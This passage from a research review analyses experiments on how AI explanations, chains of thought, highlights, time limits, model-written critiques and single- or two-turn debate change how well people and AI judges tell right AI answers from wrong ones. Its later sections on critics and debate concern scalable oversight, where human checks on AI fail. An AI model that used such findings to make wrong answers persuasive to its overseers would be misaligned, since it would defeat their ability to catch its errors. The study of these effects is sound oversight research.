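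### Skin diagnoses by lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gave AI diagnoses to people with very different levels of medical training. In one experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of them. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw highlighted regions of the image, similar images, or an explanation that GPT-4V wrote to support the diagnosis.

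| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Highlighted regions | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The changes are in percentage points, compared with judging alone. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, any drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong equals the rise in acceptance of its wrong answers. Written explanations therefore raised acceptance of right answers by 4.8 points more than showing only the diagnosis did, and acceptance of wrong answers by 6.5 points more. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, with no sign that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

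Written explanations nevertheless produced the highest overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right. At these rates, explanations would lead to higher accuracy than diagnoses alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Lay people were at risk because they could not tell which explanations to reject. GPT-4V seldom invented features, but it cited ambiguous ones. For example, it supported a wrong diagnosis of melanoma by pointing out that the two halves of a mole did not match, which can also happen with a harmless mole.

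In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed the disease in each of 12 photographs. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time, and AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong AI diagnoses hardly lowered their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from the AI's errors.

That conclusion is doubtful, because physicians who would have named the wrong disease anyway lose no accuracy by copying the AI's wrong answer. If physicians could identify about 11.5% of these cases unaided, bad advice could lower their accuracy by at most about 11.5 points. Lay people started at almost 70% on their easier task, so their accuracy could fall much further.

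Xu and colleagues therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and compared how many in each group were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the AI was right. The students were somewhat more likely to be deferential. But this measure has a similar problem. Each person saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses, so a physician who ignored the AI would still have roughly a three in four chance of counting as deferential, just from not knowing the answers. So the students could have been deferential more often because they knew less about skin diseases, not because they trusted the AI more.

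The physicians did not clearly benefit from explanations either. Their accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written explanations and by 25.8 with diagnoses alone, a difference that could be due to chance. But their confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than when they worked alone (a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0.08). Experts may therefore use explanations to decide how sure to be, even when their diagnoses are no more accurate than they would be without the explanations.

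### Chains of thought for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favorable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis with little or no explanation.

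| Shown to the radiologist | GPT-4's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 1.4–2.0 |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | −0.2–0.8 |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 1.8–2.1 |

Some figures are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report separate rates for correct and incorrect explanations. The d′ values are calculated from those rates. "Followed" means the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's. For the list, the figures refer to GPT-4's first choice.

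In the radiology experiment, the chain of thought improved on the short answer mainly by leading radiologists to follow more of GPT-4's right diagnoses. They followed about 30% of the wrong ones either way, so unlike the lay people in the skin experiment, they did not accept more errors. Spitzer and colleagues write that the chain of thought helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors, but this is true only compared with the list of five diagnoses, which led them to follow most of the wrong ones.

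Some of the improvement came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote a chain of thought. Radiologists still did better with the chain of thought after Spitzer and colleagues controlled for this statistically. But the difference was not significant on the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the chain of thought and 89.6% with the short answer.

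Greater specialization did not make the steps more useful. On cases from their own subspecialty, specialists gained 13.0 points from the chain of thought and 7.9 from the short answer, so the reasoning itself added about 5 points, compared with about 7 for the whole sample. The comparison is rough because many participants belonged to more than one specialty and the specialists' figure covers fewer cases. All the participants were radiologists, so the experiment cannot show how the same text would have affected novices.

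### Experience and wrong advice

Better evidence that experience helps people tell right answers from wrong ones comes from an experiment without written reasoning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

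| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups followed about four in five of the right suggestions. If we count every incorrect rating in the last column as acceptance of the wrong suggestion, d′ was about zero for inexperienced readers and 0.8 for very experienced ones. Very experienced readers were therefore better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But even they rated more than half of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was wrong.

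Knowing about AI does not fully protect physicians from trusting it too much either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

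About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians with flawed recommendations ranked the right disease first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower, or 37 by the researchers' adjusted estimate. Everyone in the trial took the course, so the training may have helped somewhat. The trial also included no novices and no group that saw only the answers, so it cannot show whether expertise or the recommendations' wording changed how well people told correct recommendations from flawed ones.

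Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. Very difficult cases, where even specialists need help, may be an exception. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians at four levels of experience diagnosed five cases of rare blood diseases. Clear differences between the levels disappeared after the physicians saw a model's candidate diagnoses.

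That result suggests that less experienced physicians gained the most, but a study with seven physicians per level could easily miss real differences. Much of the benefit came from the list of diagnoses itself, which can remind a physician of a disease even without an explanation. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior physicians, but warns that its 42 participants were too few to show that the benefits were equal.

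### Experts judging innovations

Experts can use their knowledge to check a diagnosis because it can turn out to be right or wrong. Their knowledge may help less with a judgment nobody can verify, such as whether an early-stage idea is promising. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), in which 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition. The researchers were from Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, which ran the competition.

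Evaluators decided whether each entry should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Each evaluator worked under two of the three conditions. Some criteria were objective and others were subjective.

Evaluators were 9 points more likely to fail an entry when they had AI help, with or without a rationale. The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry or failing it on objective grounds. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on subjective grounds, which evaluators were least able to check, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often with a rationale than without one.

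These effects were similar for the 72 evaluators classed as experts and the 156 classed as community screeners. This is some evidence that expertise doesn't protect against persuasion on subjective questions. But Lane and colleagues counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, including employees and financial sponsors, so some of these experts may have known little about health care.

It is less certain whether the rationales made decisions worse. The same team's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) covers 3,002 decisions and reports that AI recommendations improved their quality with or without rationales. Adding rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve decisions further. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) describes a newer version of the paper, in which only recommendations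 without rationales improved decisions. With rationales, evaluators rejected substantially more entries that an expert panel wanted to advance, and they corrected fewer of GPT-4's mistakes.

None of these accounts gives error rates for each condition, so d′ cannot be calculated. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, and 54% of the time when they could not see its recommendation. So most of the influence came from the recommendation. The rationale seems to have changed which recommendations people followed, making them give more weight to rejections. In both experts and non-experts, this looks more like acceptance bias than better discrimination. The benchmark was the opinion of four experts, so an entry that evaluators rejected "wrongly" by that standard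 might still have failed.

Lane and colleagues suggest that skill in questioning an AI matters separately from knowledge of the field. They recorded mouse clicks and found that evaluators who looked more closely at GPT-4's objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, especially when they were shown a rationale. However, evaluators who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for their own view.

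### Information that the AI does not have

An evaluator who knows something the AI was never told only needs to remember that the AI lacked that information, rather than find a false step in its reasoning.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how well people do this. They asked 752 people recruited online to play hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. The right decision was determined by a formula that weighted education at 1, experience at 1.2 and personality fit at 1.5.

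Chen and colleagues never gave the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score for personality fit. Participants did not see the score for the first 20 candidates but did for the next 20, when they were also told that the AI did not have it. Participants made a decision about each candidate, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw no reasoning, a second saw one line of reasoning and a third saw three that reached the same recommendation.

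| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, personality fit also known | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy once personality fit was known | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People in every group used the extra information, disagreeing with the AI more often and making much better decisions. But those who saw reasoning disagreed less than those who saw none, and their accuracy rose by two or three points less. Extensive reasoning had about the same effect on agreement as brief reasoning, which counts against the idea that longer text is always more persuasive.

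"Crowds out" is a strong term for this effect, because participants shown extensive reasoning still got more than 80% of the improvement that the group without reasoning got. Part of the gap may also be due to their starting out more accurate, which would make their improvement smaller even if both groups finished at the same level. Chen and colleagues report that when people and the AI had the same information, seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate, because they followed an AI that was better than they were.

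The increase in agreement is firmer evidence. Among the 20 candidates whose personality fit was known, people who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it on nearly one more candidate than people who did not, although nothing in the reasoning could make up for the missing score. The published agreement rates do not separate right recommendations from wrong ones, so it is unclear exactly how the reasoning changed people's ability to tell them apart. The simplest interpretation is that it lowered their threshold for accepting the AI's view.

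The participants had learned about personality fit only minutes earlier, from a number on a screen. A manager who has interviewed a candidate might hold on to their own impression of fit more firmly. Chen and colleagues also point out that real experts could be more confident in their own knowledge or more impressed by reasoning in the language of their field.

### AI judges

Developers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, and weaker judges behave much like the lay people in the skin experiment. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that the small model Qwen3-8B accepted about 50% of wrong answers to factual questions when it saw no reasoning and 86% when it did. For the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, seeing the reasoning reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 29% to 8%, but also reduced acceptance of right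 ones from 91% to 56%. By these rates, which are calculated from the published figures, the stronger judge became stricter but no more discerning, as its d′ fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models on questions about images. Explanations made 12 of them more likely to accept answers, but d′ did not clearly change on average. These results do not settle the question about people, because a model processes all the text it receives, while a person may skip it. A weak model is also weak at most things, whereas someone who knows nothing about skin diseases may be very good at noticing a bad argument.

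### Which prediction fares best

The evidence best supports the prediction that novices are the most easily misled, though they may also benefit the most. Written explanations led lay people to accept more of an AI's answers about skin lesions, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. The value of an explanation to a novice can therefore depend almost entirely on how reliable the AI is.

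Experts seem better at rejecting wrong advice, as the mammography experiment shows most clearly. But they had this advantage without seeing any reasoning, so it probably came from their own knowledge of the images. Little evidence supports the prediction that experts gain most from seeing the reasoning because they can check its steps. The closest evidence comes from radiologists who read chains of thought. Compared with colleagues who saw a short answer, they followed more right diagnoses but didn't catch more wrong ones.

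No experiment described here gave experts and novices the same AI answers, with and without reasoning, and reported how often each group accepted right and wrong ones. The skin study came close, but the task it gave both groups was so hard that physicians almost never judged correctly on their own. A better test would use questions that experts answer correctly perhaps 70% of the time, and would record each person's own answer before showing the AI's. Researchers could then tell whether experts who accepted a wrong answer had first answered correctly themselves.

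## How much time the evaluator has, and when the reasoning appears

An expert who could check every step may not have time to. Displayed steps could help hurried readers most, because checking a calculation usually takes less time than doing it. But these readers could also be the most likely to be misled, because if they can't read the steps closely, they may notice only that the steps look thorough and accept the answer.

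A time limit can make people accept more wrong answers even if nobody is persuaded by the steps. The evaluator in the earlier example catches 80% of wrong steps and raises a false alarm on 3% of right ones. If this person has time to check only four of an answer's eight steps and assumes the other four are right, they will miss any error in those four.

| | Checks all eight steps | Checks four |
|---|---|---|
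| Right answers accepted | 78% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16% | 53% |
| d′ (discrimination) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| c (acceptance bias) | 0.1 | −0.6 |

Evaluators who are short on time are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more likely to accept both. In an experiment, this would be hard to distinguish from being persuaded by the reasoning. A layout that halved the time needed to check each step would reverse the effect, but only if evaluators used the time they saved to check the remaining steps.

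### Highlighted facts and a two-minute limit

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested a layout that should make checking faster. In a *highlighted chain of thought*, the model repeats the question and marks its key facts, then marks where its reasoning uses them. The marks appear on screen as colored highlights that link the reasoning to the question.

Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic problems and questions about a text. Half the answers in the pool were wrong, with errors the models had made themselves. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them, so differences in wording cannot explain the results. Each student had at most two minutes per answer and no scratch paper.

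| | Plain text | Highlighted text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct verdicts on right answers | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct verdicts on wrong answers | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| d′ | 1.39 | 1.14 |
| c | −0.11 | −0.45 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy. Highlights cut the time students took by about a quarter, a much larger reduction than Zhou and colleagues found with interactive displays. But the students seem to have used the saved time to finish sooner rather than to check more. They accepted 45% of wrong answers with highlights and 28% without them, and the highlights did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

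The evidence for the drop in accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence for the gain on right answers. If the two groups were about equal in size, the drop is about 2.6 times its standard error. The gain is 0.9 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

The results probably exaggerate the harm a little, because the researchers counted running out of time as judging the answer incorrect. The plain-text group was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised its score on wrong answers. But timeouts probably don't explain the whole difference. They would have to make up at least 38% of that group's verdicts on wrong answers, and they made up at most 21% of its verdicts on right answers, since it accepted 79% of those.

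The wrong answers that students accepted suggest how highlights can mislead. In one text about a football game, Garrett Hartley kicked three field goals in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted only two of them and answered "2". A reader who follows the highlights will confirm both kicks and may never look for a third. In another problem, a festival costs ¥420, Arash has ¥90 and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model correctly calculated the club's share as ¥84 but did not subtract it, so it answered ¥330 instead of ¥246. Highlights make it easier to check the facts a model used, but both of these errors were omissions. Park and colleagues' participants also had the most trouble noticing omissions.

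### The break-even point for highlights

Highlights raised accuracy on right answers by 5.7 percentage points and lowered it on wrong ones by 17.4. If the AI is right a share M of the time, highlights improve total accuracy only when

M × 5.7 > (1 − M) × 17.4

which means that M must be above about 75%.

| Share of AI answers that are right | Accuracy with plain text | Accuracy with highlights | Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 answers, plain text | Same, with highlights |
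|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 139 | 226 |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 69 | 113 |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |

When an AI is right 90% of the time, highlights raise readers' accuracy in judging its answers by more than three percentage points. For every 1,000 answers, readers accept about 51 more right ones, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Highlights therefore do more good than harm only if accepting a wrong answer is less than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one.

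The time saved by highlights can lead people to accept even more wrong answers, because they judge more answers per hour. In an hour, someone judging this AI's answers in plain text would get through about 58 and accept 1.6 wrong ones. With highlights, they would get through about 76 and accept 3.4 wrong ones.

The 75% break-even point is very uncertain because the estimated gain on right answers is very uncertain. If the true gain were twice as large, the break-even point would be about 61%. If highlights did not help with right answers at all, no AI would be accurate enough to make them worthwhile.

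Nguyen and colleagues used the same reasoning to estimate that highlights would raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 sets of test questions. Most of the models did well on these questions, so the gains on right answers outweighed the losses on wrong ones. On SpartQA, a set of spatial questions that the models often got wrong, they estimated a loss of about two points. These estimates assume that people would judge all 17 kinds of question the way the students judged the two kinds in the experiment. They also compare highlighted reasoning only with plain reasoning, because the experiment didn't test showing the answer alone.

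### Changing the time limit

Nguyen and colleagues gave everyone the same two minutes, so their experiment shows how highlights work under a time limit but not how the limit itself affects people. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the time pressure. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended a medicine and gave one intermediate step as its explanation.

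For example, the AI recommended tranquilizers for an alien because the alien had low blood pressure. Low blood pressure was not among the observed symptoms, but the alien had brain fog, which leads to low blood pressure under one of the rules. Under another rule, low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. A reader could check each step separately, so the explanation was close to very short decomposed reasoning.

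The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per alien. It turned red when the time was up, but they could keep working. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with the timer throughout or without it.

| | Without timer | With timer |
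|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with advice shown first | 77% | 74% |
| Accuracy with advice shown after an initial answer | 79% | 76% |
| Flawed advice followed when shown first | 41% | 59% |
| Flawed advice followed when shown after an initial answer | 36% | 44% |
| Average time with advice shown first | 76 seconds | 41 seconds |
| Average time with advice shown after an initial answer | 79 seconds | 55 seconds |

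The timer made people who saw the advice first follow flawed advice significantly more often. But it also increased the AI's advantage over working alone for this group from 11 points to 23, because people without the AI did much worse when they hurried. Following flawed advice also lowered scores less than it might seem, because half of the flawed recommendations were acceptable medicines that earned half credit. Accepting one of these may be sensible when many patients are waiting.

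An earlier experiment with 159 people found that a timer did not significantly increase overreliance when advice came first (51% without the timer and 56% with it). Each participant alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the timer. After their first timed shift, participants kept working fast even without the timer, so they were still hurrying in many of the untimed shifts. The second experiment is better evidence because it avoided this problem.

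Neither experiment included a group that saw the recommendation without the explanation, so the checkable step may have reduced overreliance or increased it. Swaroop and colleagues ask whether a recommendation alone would give similar results.

Specialists also moved closer to an AI's estimates under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images with an AI's estimate and visual explanations beside them. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. On a scale where 0 means keeping their earlier estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, they averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it.

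This shift is statistically significant but small, and the countdown did not make one kind of serious mistake more common. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumor cells. The experts switched from a correct judgment about whether a sample met that threshold to the AI's incorrect one in 19 of 280 cases, both with and without the countdown. Their average error in these cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4), but the difference could be chance because there were so few cases. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the change in the experts' estimates may be ordinary inconsistency, which a countdown could also increase.

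Some experiments vary the time limit and others vary how the reasoning is laid out, but none appears to have varied both. We therefore don't know whether splitting an answer into steps helps hurried readers more or less than unhurried ones.

### Advice before or after one's own answer

One reason hurry increases overreliance may be *anchoring*: people start from the first figure or answer they see and adjust it too little. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats time as a resource for making that adjustment and argues that stopping early can be a reasonable trade of accuracy for time. In its experiments, people who had more time relied more on their own knowledge and less on an AI's prediction.

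If this is right, people in a hurry should stay close to whichever answer they started with, the AI's or their own. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) studied people who answered before seeing the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary, giving participants less time to revise their answers usually made them rely on the AI less, while giving them less time for the initial answer had no consistent effect.

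This fits the anchoring account and explains why time pressure can seem to have opposite effects in different experiments. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit it only partly. With the timer, people who answered first followed flawed advice less often than those who saw the advice first, but the timer did not reduce their reliance on the AI. It also gave them less time for their initial answers, which may have made them less confident in those answers.

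Making everyone answer before seeing the AI's advice would slow down people who don't need to. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked at participants who sometimes answered first and sometimes saw the advice first, and divided them by how often they followed flawed advice. On hard questions under time pressure, those who followed it most often scored 70% when they answered first and 55% when they saw the advice first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first.

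Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied how much time people had and when they could use an LLM. They asked 393 people to write an essay, in the role of city council members, about whether to accept a polluting company's settlement offer. Participants had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and references to the documents.

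| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When time was short, people wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start than if they had it only at the end. With 30 minutes, those who had it only at the end did better, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. Extra time helped people who began on their own much more than those who began with the chatbot.

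Writing an essay is different from judging an AI's answer, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluators. The closest measure is how well people judged whether the documents were trustworthy. With 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout judged 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for those who never had it. Even with plenty of time, people with constant access to an AI did not examine the sources more carefully than people without one.

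### Reasoning shown at once, after a delay or on request

A developer can also change when the reasoning appears relative to the AI's answer. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 68 people and simple factual questions. For 23 of them, the reasoning appeared with the answer. Another 22 saw it after a short delay that depended on its length, and the remaining 23 had to press a button to see it.

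Each participant saw six answers, three with sound reasoning and three with a flawed version. The researchers also ended some of the texts with a sentence that expressed certainty or doubt, such as "I am confident in my reasoning".

| Condition | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Reasoning shown at once | 89% |
| Reasoning shown after a delay | 95% |
| Reasoning shown on request | 88% |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
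| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Expression of certainty | 96% |
| No expression of certainty or doubt | 91% |
| Expression of doubt | 84% |

The timing of the reasoning made no significant difference to acceptance, trust or confidence, while flawed steps and expressions of certainty affected all of them. This is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter, because the groups were small and the 95% interval for the difference between delayed and immediate reasoning runs from about −2 to +14 percentage points. The experiment was much more sensitive to the effects of flawed steps and expressed certainty, because every participant saw both sound and flawed reasoning and all three endings.

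The experiment also may not have tested whether people catch wrong answers. In the published example, the flawed reasoning places Miami in California but still reaches the correct answer, that Miami is not on the American West Coast. Someone who noticed the error and rejected the answer would have made the wrong decision. If the other questions worked the same way, the drop from 94% to 86% is a rise in underreliance.

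Expressions of certainty are more worrying, because a single sentence about confidence changed acceptance by 12 points, while a flaw in the reasoning itself changed it by 8. Still, several participants said they read the reasoning to check the AI's logic, and some wanted a summary first, with the full version on request. Sun and colleagues recommend that kind of display, but their experiment did not test it.

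### Long series of tasks

People may also check less carefully as they get tired or used to an AI. Zhang, Tong and colleagues point out in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that experiments on AI advice often give each participant 20 to 50 similar tasks in a row. If people stop paying attention partway through, these experiments will show more overreliance than occurs when someone asks an AI a few questions a day.

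Researchers at LMU Munich and the research institute fortiss had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options. A simple AI suggested an occupation and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw which words had influenced its suggestion. About half did all the tasks in one session, and the others did them in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Every block of five tasks contained one wrong suggestion, so the researchers could track overreliance over time.

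In most conditions, acceptance of wrong suggestions rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or 13 points from the first block to the last. In the single-session groups, the time people spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. People also agreed with the AI more often overall, so they seem to have become more willing to accept any suggestion.

Tiredness is only one possible cause. People may also learn to trust an AI that is right four times out of five. The short sessions were meant to distinguish between these explanations, but they did not clearly reduce overreliance. Participants found ten sessions annoying, so the shorter sessions may not have made the work less tiresome.

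The one exception to the upward trend was among people who had short sessions without explanations, whose overreliance fell slightly over the series. It rose among people who had short sessions with explanations, which could mean that explanations encourage people to stop checking. But each condition had only about 12 people, and the analysis used averages for each block, which makes the trends look more certain than they are.

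This problem could affect several experiments described earlier. Participants judged 50 reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, and each worked through 40 items in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. But long series cannot fully explain overreliance, because Kim and colleagues asked only eight questions and their participants still accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

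## Objections, sources and questions shown beside the steps

Nearly all the explanations described so far supported the AI's answer. Readers had little to weigh against them, so overreliance could come from seeing only one side rather than from the reasoning itself. If so, developers could keep the steps and add an objection, the case for another answer, a source or a question for the reader. Each addition takes time to read and could make people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. It therefore helps people judge answers only if it makes them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′).

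### Critiques written by a model

A critique points out possible flaws in an answer. This should help people judge the answer, because checking a possible flaw usually takes less work than finding one. But a critic that objects to right and wrong answers equally often only makes people more suspicious.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid workers to list the flaws in summaries of long texts. Some workers also saw up to eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt or edit. Each summary in one set contained a hard-to-detect flaw that its writer had included deliberately. Workers found 45% of these flaws with the critiques and 27% without, and took about the same time per flaw they listed.

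The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. The valid share hardly changed, from 73% without critiques to 71% with them. But workers made more objections when they had critiques. Valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

Workers shown critiques found fault with 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Some of those summaries surely deserved the lower rating. But the model critiqued even flawless summaries, and nobody established which ones those were, so the experiment cannot show how often the critiques turned people against a good summary.

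OpenAI's next study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), trained a critic called CriticGPT on programs into which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. One program was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir". It just checked whether the file's path started with those letters, and CriticGPT correctly flagged that a folder with a similar name would pass. CriticGPT also listed as a fault that the program could only read files, though nobody had asked for one that could write them.

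CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who took about 50 minutes per program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist and raised more trivial complaints. Contractors who edited its critiques missed fewer bugs than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, so a developer has to balance missed bugs against false reports.

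McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a reviewer had rated flawless. When it raised an objection, a second reviewer who could read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers rated 6% of answers first rated flawless similarly badly. The critic drew attention to problems that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections did not lead to a much lower rating. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers to which the critic objected.

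In the most direct test of whether critiques help people tell right answers from wrong ones, critiques from an early model of about GPT-4's size did not significantly help. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one right and one wrong, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to choose and could not run the code. General suspicion could not improve their scores, because they had to pick one solution even if they distrusted both. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the model could not find the bugs itself, since they had needed many attempts to produce solutions that were hard enough to tell apart. Current models would find more of those bugs, but their own mistakes may also be harder to find.

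Someone must also decide whether a critique is right. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes adding critiques of critiques. The idea is that each new level gives people two texts to compare, and people are often better at comparing two things than at judging one alone.

### Both sides, with quotations and a time limit

Another way to correct a one-sided display is to show the reader arguments for two answers and let them choose. This idea comes from AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two equally capable AI systems argue before a human judge. Its supporters expect lies to be harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can expose them.

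Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a simple version of debate with human writers. Each question was about a story of roughly 5,000 words and had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. For each answer, a writer who knew the story made the best case in at most 500 characters and selected one to three quotations. The 194 judges then had 90 seconds with the story and were given either no help, the quotations alone, or the quotations and arguments.

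Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not help. About a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments, but these judges were no more or less accurate than the others.

The two arguments did not respond to each other, so neither could rebut a lie in the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same team added a rebuttal to each argument and gave judges up to five minutes. The 16 judges, who were the better-performing half of a larger group, could also abstain.

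| | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Right, before the rebuttals | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Right, after the rebuttals | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Wrong, after the rebuttals | 17.5% | 20.7% |

None of the differences was significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges should answer only if they were at least 75% sure, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments, and abstained about a fifth of the time. Paying people to be careful reduced mistakes but also meant they answered fewer questions, while the arguments had no clear effect.

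### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

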